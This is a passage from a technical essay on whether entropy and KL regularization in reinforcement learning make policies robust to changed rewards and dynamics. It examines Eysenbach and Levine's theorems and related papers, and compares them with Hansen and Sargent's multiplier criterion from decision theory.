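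The budget ε is a problem, though. The following calculation for a single step is not in the paper. With a uniform reference policy, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

E_π[Δ] ≤ log Σ_a exp(Δ(a)) − H(π).

The set limits the first term on the right to ε, so the adversary can lower the expected reward by at most ε − H(π). It reaches that amount with Δ(a) = log π(a) + ε. The worst case is therefore

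E_π[r] + H(π) − ε.

This equals the MaxEnt score only if ε = 0, but the theorem requires ε to be positive. The proof leaves out the constant −ε when it replaces the constraint with a penalty. Because ε is the same for every policy, the omission doesn't change which policy is best, but it overstates the guarantee by ε. With rewards of 2 and 1, the optimal policy's worst case is 2.313 if ε = 0, 1.620 if ε = log 2, and 1.313 if ε = 1. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine use a version of the set that corresponds to ε = 0. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* also uses a budget ε in its proof, where it fixes the additive constant that the conditions for the worst-case reward leave undetermined.

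Eysenbach and Levine tested the theorem on four simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. They compared MaxEnt RL with SVG-0, a standard method that also learns stochastic policies, and with fictitious play, which uses an adversarial reward at each update. They used five random seeds and an entropy coefficient of 1/5. Both MaxEnt RL and standard reinforcement learning earned high ordinary returns, but only MaxEnt RL did well on the worst-case reward, r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − log π(a | s).

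This is weak evidence of robustness. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the test scores each policy on expected reward plus entropy. MaxEnt RL trains for this same objective, apart from the size of the coefficient, and the other methods don't. A nearly deterministic policy does badly on this test even if it would cope well with the errors that occur in practice.

Another of their experiments uses reward functions that don't depend on the policy. They generated ten problems, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions, and looked for a policy with a high expected reward under the worst candidate. Their method searches for a training reward r* that satisfies

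Σ_a exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1

for every candidate r′, and then finds the MaxEnt policy for r*. On average, it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. A uniform policy achieved 60%, and a policy that maximized the lowest candidate reward for each action achieved 56%. The method needs a list of the possible rewards, however, which a designer who simply adds an entropy bonus doesn't have.

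### The dispute over entropy

The condition on r* requires each term in the sum to be less than 1, so r* must be lower than every candidate reward for every action. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that MaxEnt RL is therefore not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. They recommend training on a pessimistic reward, one that is lower than the true reward.

With rewards of 2 and 1, β = 1 and ε = 0, the original rewards correspond to Δ = (0, 0). The sum of exp(Δ) is then 2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the original rewards are not in their own robust set. The worst case for the optimal policy is Δ = (−0.313, −1.313), which raises both rewards to 2.313. The guarantee is higher than the largest training reward because it covers only cases in which every reward is higher than in training. Brekelmans and colleagues object that a useful guarantee should include cases in which some rewards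 fall.

Increasing the entropy coefficient β seems to make the policy less robust. If both rewards are raised by the same amount, that amount must be at least β log 2 to satisfy the constraint, which is 0.173 for β = 0.25 and 2.773 for β = 4. The set of rewards that satisfy the constraint for a larger β lies inside the set for a smaller one, and Eysenbach and Levine conclude, with some surprise, that robustness falls as β rises. Yet in the main text they write that only relatively large coefficients provide robustness.

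Brekelmans and colleagues trace the problem to a missing normalization. A bare entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a "reference policy" that gives every action a weight of 1, so that the weights for n actions add up to n. Giving each action a weight of 1/n subtracts β log n from the objective and raises the limit on the sum of exp(Δ/β) from 1 to n. The original reward is then always in the set, and the set grows with β. For rewards of 2 and 1, the two versions compare as follows:

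| β | Optimal share of the better action | Guaranteed reward with entropy | Guaranteed reward with KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 2.005 | 1.831 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 4.304 | 1.531 |

The policies in each row are identical. As β rises, the entropy guarantee grows because it covers only increasingly high rewards, while the KL guarantee falls because the adversary becomes stronger.

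In a one-step problem, the fix is to choose a different budget. Setting ε = log n in Theorem 4.1 turns the entropy set into the KL set for β = 1, so the constant that the proof dropped accounts for the whole difference between the two sets. Over many steps, a single constant can account for the difference only if every state has the same number of actions and the policy doesn't affect the length of the episode. These are also the conditions under which entropy and KL lead to the same policy.

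The dispute is about which rewards to count as covered, and it makes no difference to what the policy earns. For any Δ, the entropy version guarantees at least

E_π[r] + β H(π) − β log Σ_a exp(Δ(a)/β),

and the KL version with a uniform reference guarantees the same number, because the two β log n terms cancel. In the earlier case with true rewards of 1.7 and 1.5, that number is 1.642, just below the 1.646 that the policy earns. Those rewards are inside the KL set but outside the entropy set. The KL version is still the better way to describe robustness, since it measures errors from the reward that the designer actually used.

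When actions are continuous, as in the four control tasks, the entropy version has a further drawback, because its worst-case reward change depends on the units used to measure the actions. It uses probability densities, which can exceed 1, and when they do, the adversary cuts the reward instead of raising it. If a policy spreads its actions evenly over an interval 0.1 meters wide, its density is 10, and with β = 1 the adversary cuts the reward by log 10, or 2.303. Measuring the same actions in centimeters divides the density by 100, and the adversary then raises the reward by 2.303. A KL penalty uses the ratio of two densities, which stays the same in any units.

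## Robustness to changes in the environment's dynamics

When an adversary changes only the rewards, the agent still visits the same states and takes the same actions. The loss is the average of Δ under an occupancy measure that stays fixed. When the adversary changes the dynamics, the agent reaches different states, and the loss depends on what those states are worth. Let V(s) be the policy's long-run value in state s under the original dynamics p. Replacing p with p̃ changes the scaled return by

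γ Σ_{s,a} μ̃(s, a) Σ_{s′} [p̃(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′),

where μ̃ is the occupancy measure under the new dynamics.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge, and a wet floor makes it slip 10% of the time. If slipping leads to a state with a value 10 lower than the intended state's, each step on the wet floor lowers the expected return by 1, before discounting. If the difference is 100, each step lowers it by 10, and if the two states have the same value, slipping doesn't change it. The robot may follow the same policy in all three cases, with the same entropy and the same KL divergence from any reference policy, so a penalty that depends only on the policy can't match all three losses.

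*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* contains a short, general proof that no entropy bonus or KL penalty can exactly reproduce a worst case over dynamics, at least when the set of dynamics doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose every reward is the same constant c. Every policy then earns c under any dynamics, so the worst case over any set of dynamics is also c. For "return plus regularizer" to equal this worst case, the regularizer must be zero. But the regularizer doesn't depend on the reward, so it must be zero for every other reward function too. At best, an inequality relates the regularized return to the worst case.

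### Eysenbach and Levine's lower bound

Theorem 4.2 of Eysenbach and Levine is an inequality of this kind. It covers episodes of T steps with positive rewards, no discounting and β = 1. The agent doesn't train on the true reward r but on a pessimistic one:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a]

The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favors states where the dynamics are already noisy, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be harder for an adversary to exploit.

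The adversary can choose any dynamics p̃ that satisfy

E[ Σ_t log Σ_{a,s′} p(s′ | s_t, a) / p̃(s′ | s_t, a) ] ≤ ε,

where the expectation runs over the states that the policy visits under the original dynamics. The ratio is large when a transition that used to be common becomes rare. As in Theorem 4.1, the adversary can divide its budget unevenly among the states. For every p̃ in this set, according to the theorem,

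MaxEnt score under p̃ with reward r ≥ T × exp(MaxEnt score under p with reward r̄).

The proof has three steps. The first turns the change in dynamics into a change in reward. It rewrites the return under p̃ as an average under p, weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities. It then uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The result is

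log E_p̃[Σ r] ≥ log T + E_p[ Σ_t ( (1/T) log r − Δ_t ) ], with Δ_t = log(p/p̃).

Here Δ_t has the same role as a reward cut did before. The second step replaces the adversary's constraint with a penalty. The third step uses the conjugate formula to turn that penalty into the joint entropy of the action and the next state. The joint entropy is the policy's entropy plus the transition entropy, which is why the transition entropy appears in r̄.

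### A check of the bound

A simple case shows that the inequality can't be right as printed. The episode has one step, two equally likely actions that each earn a reward of 2, and only one possible next state. The dynamics therefore can't vary, so the ordinary return is always 2 and the left side, the MaxEnt score, is 2 + log 2, or 2.69. The pessimistic reward is log 2 and the policy's entropy adds another log 2, so the right side is exp(2 log 2) = 4. Over ten such steps, the left side is 26.9 and the right side is 20,480.

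The mistake appears to be in the second step of the proof in the appendix, which drops the constant −ε just as the proof of Theorem 4.1 does. Here the last line takes an exponential, so the constant becomes a factor. The corrected bound, which is also a bound on the ordinary return, is

E_p̃[Σ r] ≥ exp(−ε) × T × exp(MaxEnt score under p with reward r̄).

In the one-step case, the original dynamics satisfy the constraint only if ε is at least log 2. With ε = log 2, the corrected bound is 4/2 = 2, which equals the ordinary return. With ten steps and ε = 10 log 2, the corrected bound is 20, which also equals the ordinary return. As in Theorem 4.1, the omission doesn't change which policy has the best bound if ε is fixed in advance. The corollary that combines changed rewards with changed dynamics has the same right side and fails the same test.

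Eysenbach and Levine also try to show that the robust set isn't trivially small. Their Lemma 4.3 states that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, and they conclude that a larger entropy coefficient enlarges the set. But a positive budget ε doesn't guarantee that the dynamics can change at all, because even the original dynamics use up some of it. With discrete states, no probability exceeds 1, so the ratios p/p̃ for each action add up to at least 1. With n actions, any dynamics therefore use at least log n of the budget per step, and the lemma never guarantees more than that, because no policy has an entropy above log n.

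For example, if the two rewards in the one-step case are 9 and 1, the best policy for r̄ takes the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%. The lemma then sets a limit of 0.325, but the only possible dynamics have a value of 0.693, so the set is empty.

The factor 1/T in the pessimistic reward can also make an agent trained as the theorem prescribes act almost at random in long episodes. Suppose the agent faces the same choice between rewards of 2 and 1 at every step, and its choice never affects the state. The best policy for r̄ takes the better action 66.7% of the time when T = 1, 51.7% when T = 10 and 50.2% when T = 100.

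In Eysenbach and Levine's continuous example, states and actions lie between −10 and 10, and the next state has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the mean by b. By direct calculation, the divergence between the original and altered dynamics is about b²/2 + 4.61 per step (the paper gives 5.65 for the constant). They note that the divergence would be infinite if the adversary left the standard deviation at 1, so the set of allowed changes excludes a steady push, such as a constant wind, that adds no noise. Even for a uniformly random policy, a shift of b = 1 halves the corrected guarantee at each step, so after ten steps it has fallen by a factor of 1,024.

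They acknowledge that their set of dynamics differs from those in standard robust control, and that MaxEnt RL may not be robust to the standard sets. They also note that computing r̄ requires knowing how noisy the dynamics are in each state, unless the noise is the same everywhere. They don't present MaxEnt RL as the best available method for robustness.

### The same argument with a KL penalty

We can avoid some of these problems by using a reference policy in the third step of the proof. The following bound isn't in the paper, but it follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

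E_p̃[Σ r] ≥ T × exp( E_p Σ_t [ (1/T) log r − KL(π‖π0) ] − δ )

Here δ is the expected sum over steps of log E[p/p̃], where the inner expectation is over actions from π0 and next states from p. For the original dynamics, δ is now zero because the ratio is 1 everywhere. The transition entropy also cancels, so the designer doesn't need to estimate it.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same state. It receives a reward of 1 when it chooses and another 1 in the state that follows. The adversary can make either action fail, which sends the agent to a state where the second reward is almost zero. The reference policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. A budget of δ = 0.118 lets the adversary make one action fail 20% of the time, or make each fail 11.1% of the time.

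| Policy | Return if nothing changes | Bound | Actual worst return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same action | 2 | 0.889 | 1.8 |
| 50/50 | 2 | 1.778 | 1.889 |

Randomizing helps because the adversary has to divide its budget between the two actions, but it helps much less than the bound suggests. An adversary that changes rewards could cut one action's reward further if it raised the other's. Here the adversary can't do the equivalent, because the other action already succeeds every time and can't be made more reliable.

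The first step of the proof, on its own, gives a guarantee with no penalty for predictable behavior. The return is at least T × exp(E_p Σ_t [(1/T) log r − KL(p‖p̃)]), where the KL term compares the two sets of transition probabilities. If the agent always takes the same action and an adversary makes that action fail 20% of the time, this bound is 1.6 instead of 0.889.

### Experiments with changed environments

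The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect strong protection, but in practice MaxEnt policies might still cope well with changes in the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine tested this on simulated robots. They describe standard task rewards, with no logarithm or transition-entropy term. In the pushing task, the usual rewards are negative, so log r is undefined. The experiments therefore test MaxEnt RL as people normally use it, not the procedure in Theorem 4.2.

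The barrier in that task was three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway between the puck and its goal. The MaxEnt policy had an entropy coefficient of 0.01, and the standard policy used the same code with a coefficient of 0.00001. The MaxEnt policy's advantage was measured over 100 episodes from a fixed starting position.

They also displaced the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Every policy did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient still did well when the displacement was large.

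In a separate test, Eysenbach and Levine evaluated MaxEnt RL on three simulated walking and running tasks with changed body masses. The comparison included PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two 2019 methods that train an agent against an adversary that disturbs its actions. They ran MaxEnt RL with a small and a large entropy coefficient, using five random seeds and 30 test episodes for each. With the large coefficient, MaxEnt RL was at least competitive with the two specialized methods.

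However, MaxEnt RL had the advantage of a newer learning algorithm. To test whether this explained the result, they gave the other methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, although PR-MDP with a larger network became the best method on the hopping task when the masses were high. The small-coefficient version of MaxEnt RL is a more direct control because it uses the same newer algorithm and differs mainly in the size of the entropy bonus.

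The experiment closest to a worst-case test had a robot insert a peg into a hole. For each trained policy, a search algorithm looked for the most harmful shift in the hole's position. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the shifts were small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the MaxEnt policy still solved the task, and beyond that neither did. This is better evidence than an average over random shifts, but the search algorithm could only move the hole. A policy that tries many approaches is well suited to finding a hole that is slightly out of place, but it might not handle a slippery peg or a weaker motor as well.

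Another experiment compared MaxEnt RL with adding noise to a standard policy. An agent had to pass close to a penalized region and then cross open space, where an L-shaped obstacle appeared at test time. The standard policy always hit the obstacle. With the same noise added everywhere, it sometimes got around the obstacle but also strayed into the penalized region. The MaxEnt policy often avoided both, because the entropy bonus let it learn to be precise near the penalized region and more random in the open space.

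### Starting from the set of possible dynamics

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) choose a set of errors and derive the penalty it requires, rather than starting with an entropy bonus and asking what it protects against. They call Eysenbach and Levine's link between entropy and changed dynamics weak, and object that treating reward and dynamics errors separately leaves it unclear how the policy would perform if both were wrong.

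The reward errors in a state form a vector with one entry for each action. If the Euclidean length of this vector is at most c_r, the worst error lowers the expected reward by c_r ‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 for a deterministic policy and about 0.707 for a 50/50 choice between two actions. Like entropy regularization, this penalty favors spreading probability over several actions, and it depends only on the policy.

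Errors in the transition probabilities do their damage through the value of the next state, so the penalty has to include the value function. If their total length in a state is at most c_p, the robust value satisfies

V(s) = E_π[ r + γ V(s′) ] − c_r ‖π_s‖ − γ c_p ‖V‖ ‖π_s‖,

where the expectation uses the original rewards and dynamics. The last term is the price of uncertain dynamics. It grows with ‖V‖, the length of the vector of values for all states. Derman and colleagues call a problem with both penalties "twice regularized", since one depends on the policy alone and the other on the policy and the values.

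The transition penalty is larger than necessary because the theorem's set of errors includes some that make the probabilities add up to more or less than 1. With one state, one action, a reward of 2 per step and γ = 0.9, the total discounted return is 20 under any valid dynamics, but the formula gives 13.8 when c_p = 0.05. If we require the errors in the probabilities to sum to zero, ‖V‖ becomes ‖V − V̄‖, where V̄ is the mean of V over states. The penalty is then zero when all states have the same value, as it should be.

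A plain entropy bonus does not depend on the values in this way. If we multiply every reward by ten, changed dynamics can do ten times as much damage and the transition penalty grows tenfold, but the entropy bonus stays the same. A designer could compensate by raising the coefficient, and may do so unintentionally when tuning it for each task. But a single coefficient still gives entropy the same weight in a state where a slip is harmless as in one where it is disastrous. The twice-regularized penalty has the same limitation unless the designer chooses a different c_p for each state, because ‖V‖ is computed over all states.

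Whether randomizing helps depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. In the formula above, the errors for all actions in a state share one limit, so a random policy forces the adversary to spread them out. If each action has its own limit, the adversary can choose the worst transitions for every action separately. The agent then does best by always taking the action with the highest worst-case value, and Derman and colleagues confirm that a deterministic policy is optimal in this case. The argument for randomizing is weaker for changes that affect many actions at once, such as a heavier robot leg or a slippery floor, than for an obstacle that blocks one route.

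The main practical benefit of this approach is speed. In a 5 × 5 grid with goals worth 1 and 10, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds using the penalty, compared with 54.8 seconds when they searched for the worst case directly. The values from the two methods agreed. Finding a good policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 118.6 seconds with the direct search.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from planning with a known model to learning from experience, including in tasks with continuous states. However, both papers restrict the size of the transition errors. With γ = 0.99 and 25 states, c_p must be below about 0.002, but moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another is already a change of length 0.014. The proven results for long tasks therefore cover only very small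 changes in the dynamics.

### Blocked routes and scattered obstacles

A bonus for visiting many states may protect better than a bonus for random actions when a change blocks a whole route. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound for the state-entropy bonus that is similar to the one in Theorem 4.2. It also has the factor exp(−ε), but it assigns zero penalty to the original dynamics. In the case with one state and a constant reward of 2, the bound is exactly 2. Adding a policy-entropy bonus with the same coefficient lowers the bound without changing the set of dynamics, though the bound may not be tight enough to show which bonus works better.

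The paper's experiments compared agents trained with no bonus, with a policy-entropy bonus, and with a state-entropy bonus plus some policy entropy to stabilize training. For each bonus, the researchers used the largest coefficient that lowered performance in the original environment by less than 5%. They trained 25 copies of each agent and tested each copy for 200 episodes.

Agents had to walk from one corner of an 8 × 8 grid to the opposite one. When the researchers added a long wall at test time, the state-entropy agent clearly did best. When they scattered seven small obstacles instead, both bonuses helped, and policy entropy did slightly better. Random actions often get an agent around a single blocked square but rarely around a wall.

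They also repeated the puck-pushing test with a barrier of three 3 cm blocks. Agents with only a policy-entropy bonus tended to vary their movements around one route, which the barrier blocked, while the state-entropy agents often went around the barrier. This result is less favorable to policy entropy than Eysenbach and Levine's, where the MaxEnt policy used many routes. The two experiments differ in the learning algorithm, the position of the barrier and how the researchers chose the coefficient, any of which could explain the different results. A policy-entropy bonus doesn't reliably produce a variety of routes, even on nearly the same task.

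A follow-up test separated the effect of varied routes from that of random actions by taking a policy trained with both bonuses and training it for 2 million more steps with the state entropy bonus alone. The policy's action entropy dropped sharply, but it handled the barrier about as well as before. In this task, most of the protection seems to have come from covering more of the state space.

The agent must estimate state entropy from a sample of episodes, which is a weakness when the sample is small. With a single episode, a long, winding path through many states gets a high estimate, so the agent may follow that same path every time. With four episodes per estimate, state entropy's advantage over policy entropy was no longer clear. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer wouldn't notice the problem without testing on altered environments.

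### When randomness does damage

An entropy bonus can also hurt when the dynamics are exactly as expected. Suppose a safe action always earns 10, and a risky one earns 20 with probability 99% and −981 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. Ordinary reinforcement learning always takes the safe action. With β = 1, the MaxEnt policy takes the risky action 49.8% of the time, because the bonus for randomizing is the same whether or not one of the actions is dangerous. It therefore receives −981 in about one episode in 200. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar construction to prove that, for any entropy coefficient, the loss in the worst outcomes can be arbitrarily large.

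*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies tasks in which success requires precision. In its simplest example, the agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a band covering 10% of the possible actions earns a reward of 1, and all other actions earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An ordinary agent goes to the good state and aims for the band.

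With an entropy coefficient of 1, the MaxEnt agent prefers the bad state. Keeping to a tenth of the action range lowers entropy by log 10, or 2.303, but raises reward by only 2. After discounting at 0.99, the soft values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one. The exact MaxEnt policy would choose the bad state about 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic, which had to use a bell-shaped distribution over actions, almost always chose the bad state.

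The paper's general theorem extends this example to any task with continuous actions. By inserting such extra states, Zhang and colleagues can make the MaxEnt-optimal policy at a chosen state follow any distribution without changing the ordinary optimal policy. If they do this at every state, the MaxEnt policy can match the worst policy in the original task. More training doesn't help, because this policy is the optimum of the MaxEnt objective.

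They then compared soft actor-critic with PPO, a widely used algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus, on six control tasks with five random seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better on the other three tasks, which included controlling a hopping robot and navigating around a wall. On the quadrotor, soft actor-critic learned well under simplified dynamics but always failed under realistic ones, where it had to control all four rotors. Automatically adjusting the entropy coefficient helped on some of the difficult tasks, but PPO remained ahead.

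These agents trained and acted under the same dynamics, so the experiment measures the harm the entropy bonus does, not the protection it gives against change. Soft actor-critic and PPO also differ in many ways besides entropy, so Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They modified soft actor-critic to ignore future entropy wherever the values with and without it differed greatly. The modified version steered the vehicle back onto its track and kept the quadrotor in the air, which suggests that entropy was a cause of the earlier failures. Designers face a tradeoff, because the protection in Eysenbach and Levine's tests appeared only with large entropy coefficients, and large coefficients also penalize precise actions too heavily.

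## The multiplier criterion of Hansen and Sargent compared with a KL-penalized policy

The multiplier criterion, which Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2001, measures how the dynamics might change by applying the KL divergence to the probabilities of events that the agent doesn't control. A penalty on the agent's own policy gives only loose protection against wrong dynamics because it doesn't measure these changes.

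### Definition and closed form

In decision theory, an act f assigns a payoff to each possible state of the world, and u(f) is the utility of that payoff. (A state here is a complete account of how chance turns out, not the situation an agent observes at one step.) P is the agent's best model of the probabilities. An ordinary agent ranks acts by their expected utility, E_P[u(f)]. An agent who uses the multiplier criterion ranks them by

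V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + θ KL(Q‖P) }.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets the multiplier criterion as a game. The agent picks an act, and Nature then picks the probabilities Q that minimize the agent's expected utility plus a penalty that grows as Q moves away from P. The penalty's coefficient θ measures how much the agent trusts P. If θ is infinite, Nature must choose Q = P, and the criterion reduces to expected utility.

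The minimum has an exact formula. Define a candidate belief

Q*(s) = P(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ) / E_P[exp(−u(f)/θ)].

By the same algebra as for the optimal KL-penalized policy,

E_Q[u(f)] + θ KL(Q‖P) = −θ log E_P[exp(−u(f)/θ)] + θ KL(Q‖Q*).

The last term is zero only when Q = Q*, so the worst-case belief is Q*, and

V(f) = −θ log E_P[exp(−u(f)/θ)].

The worst-case belief is another exponential tilt, but the minus sign in the exponent makes bad outcomes more likely. For a bet with utilities of 0 and 2 that P treats as equally likely, and with θ = 1, the worst-case belief raises the probability of the bad outcome from 50% to 88.1%. This lowers the expected utility from 1 to 0.238. Adding the KL penalty of 0.328 gives the bet's value, 0.566.

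Hansen and Sargent also proposed a constraint version, which drops the KL penalty and instead requires nature to keep KL(Q‖P) at or below a limit η. With η = 0.328, nature chooses the same belief for this bet, but the value is only 0.238 because the penalty is no longer added to the agent's expected utility. The two versions can rank acts differently. The bet ranks above a sure utility of 0.4 under the multiplier criterion but below it under the constraint version. According to Strzalecki, applied work uses the multiplier version because it is easier to handle mathematically.

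### How Hansen and Sargent choose θ

A value of θ is hard to judge by its size, because if we double every utility, we must also double θ to get the same worst-case belief. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent instead judge θ by detection-error probabilities, which measure how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from P.

The calculation starts with a trial value of θ and its worst-case model. A statistician sees T observations from either the baseline model or this worst-case model, and picks the one with the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability p is the average of the probabilities of the two possible mistakes. If p is close to 50%, the statistician can hardly tell the models apart, and the agent's fear of the worst-case model is reasonable. If p is close to zero, the agent fears a model that the statistician could almost certainly have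 ruled out from the data.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture based on a 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, applies the method to consumption in the United States. In its simpler model, log consumption grows each quarter by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0.495% and a standard deviation σ of 0.5%. Utility is the logarithm of consumption, with a quarterly discount factor γ of 0.995. The worst case leaves the standard deviation alone and lowers the mean by w standard deviations, where

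w = σ / ((1 − γ)θ) and p = Φ(−w√T/2),

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 235 quarters of data, p is 10% when w = 0.167 and θ = 5.98. Worst-case growth is then 0.411% a quarter. Almost 59 years of data would leave the statistician with a one-in-ten chance of picking the wrong model, yet after 60 years the slower growth would leave typical consumption about 18% lower.

In the lecture's second model, consumption returns to a steady trend after each shock, and the same p of 10% requires a θ of about 1.20. An agent with the same θ in both models would therefore guard against very different amounts of error, so the lecture holds p fixed when it compares them.

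The formula also makes the agent trust the model more as data accumulate. With p fixed, quadrupling the data halves w and doubles θ. The coefficient β on a policy's KL has no such calibration. We could calculate how easily an observer would distinguish π from π0 by watching the agent act, but the designer already knows both policies, and we would not learn from the result how wrong the reward might be.

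### The axioms behind the criterion

The multiplier criterion belongs to a larger family. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterized agents who rank acts by

min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) }.

These are variational preferences. The function u describes the agent's attitude to risk, where the probabilities are known, and the cost c describes its attitude to ambiguity, where they are unknown. Setting c(Q) = θ KL(Q‖P) gives the multiplier criterion. Setting c to zero inside some set of beliefs and to infinity outside it gives the maxmin criterion of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which takes the worst expected utility over that set. Hansen and Sargent's constraint version is an example of the maxmin criterion.

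Two of the axioms matter most. The first is a preference for hedging: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Under the second, if two acts are each mixed with the same sure payoff in the same proportions, replacing that payoff with a different one must not reverse the agent's preference between the mixtures.

By design, this second axiom allows the proportions to matter. At θ = 1, the agent prefers a sure utility of 0.6 to the bet on 0 or 2, which is worth 0.566. If we halve all the utilities by mixing with a sure zero, the sure option falls to 0.3, but the bet, now on 0 or 1, is still worth 0.380. The agent now prefers the bet, because doubts about the model matter less when less is at stake. The maxmin criterion can't produce this reversal, because halving every utility also halves the worst case.

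Strzalecki showed that an agent with variational preferences who also obeys Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle must use the multiplier criterion, provided the agent considers at least three mutually exclusive events possible. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome outside some event, replacing that shared outcome with another can't reverse the preference between them.

Together, these axioms require the divergence to be KL, although none of them refers to it. The sure-thing principle implies that the agent ranks acts by E_P[φ(u(f))] for some increasing function φ. Variational preferences imply that adding the same constant to every utility can't change the ranking. The only concave functions φ that satisfy both conditions are straight lines, which give expected utility, and −exp(−u/θ), which gives the closed form of the multiplier criterion. Replacing KL with any other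 divergence would violate the sure-thing principle.

### Caution and ordinary risk aversion

The same formula makes caution about the model hard to distinguish from a dislike of risk. Ranking acts by −θ log E_P[exp(−u(f)/θ)] is equivalent to ranking them by E_P[−exp(−u(f)/θ)], which is the expected utility of someone who fully trusts P but has a utility function more risk-averse than u. A person who values the bet at 0.566 might doubt the odds or might dislike gambling. If every bet depends on events with unknown probabilities, no set of choices can show which explanation is correct.

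Strzalecki solves this by adding bets with known probabilities, as in a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which color they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. If winning has a utility of 2 and losing 0, a multiplier agent with θ = 1 values a bet on the first urn at 1 and a bet on the second at 0.566. An expected-utility agent who considers red and black equally likely in the second urn values the two bets equally. An experimenter can therefore estimate u from the price a person accepts for the first bet, and θ from the price for the second.

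Macroeconomic data cannot separate doubts about the model from risk aversion. In QuantEcon's consumption model, the multiplier agent with θ = 5.98 has exactly the same preferences as an agent who trusts the model and has a risk-aversion coefficient of 34.4. Economists had already needed a coefficient of about 50 to explain the returns on shares. Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds such values in people's insurance deductibles or investment portfolios. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent replied that the large coefficient reflects moderate doubts about the model.

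Both interpretations fit the data equally well, but they imply different values for smoother consumption. In the lecture's calculation at p = 10%, removing the ordinary ups and downs of consumption is worth about 0.25% of consumption to the agent, and removing the doubts about the model is worth another 0.083 in log consumption, or about 8%. If the agent is instead just very risk averse, the whole amount is the value of smoother consumption. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* describes a similar problem in a model of saving, where data on consumption and investment alone can't separate a concern for robustness from a different degree of impatience.

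### Doubts about several models at once

An agent may have more than one model and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a policymaker with several climate models. They call models with a scientific or economic rationale "structured". All other probability distributions are "unstructured", and their only role is to represent the ways in which the structured models could be wrong. If M is the set of structured models, the KL version of their criterion is

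min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + θ × min over P in M of KL(Q‖P) }.

The penalty on nature's choice of model depends on its distance from the nearest structured model. Calculating the multiplier value under each structured model and taking the lowest gives the same result. Suppose one model gives a 50% chance of winning the bet that pays 0 or 2, and another gives a 40% chance. With θ = 1, the multiplier values are 0.566 and 0.424, so the bet is worth 0.424. An agent who was sure that one of the two models was right would use the maxmin criterion and value the bet at 0.8. The multiplier value is lower because the agent fears that neither model is right.

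Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings. The first places one act above another only if it does better under every structured model, allowing for misspecification, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second completes the ranking cautiously, placing a sure payoff above an uncertain act unless the first ranking favors the act. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues take the set of models as given and don't infer an agent's doubts from its choices, so the difficulty of separating doubt from risk aversion doesn't affect their argument.

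### The same formula with the opposite sign

Now suppose the agent controls which payoff it receives. Two actions earn rewards of 0 and 2, the reference policy is 50/50 and β = 1. The KL-penalized policy takes the better action 88.1% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.762. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.328 leaves a soft value of 1.434.

The probabilities and the KL divergence are the same as in nature's worst case, but the probabilities have moved in the opposite direction and the agent pays for the move. In general, the multiplier value of a set of payoffs is minus the soft value of the same payoffs with their signs reversed. For payoffs of 0 and 2, the two values lie equally far from the mean of 1:

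| Coefficient (θ or β) | Multiplier value | Soft value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.173 | 1.827 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 1.434 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 1.050 |

When θ and β are large, the multiplier value is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ, and the soft value is approximately the mean plus the variance divided by 2β.

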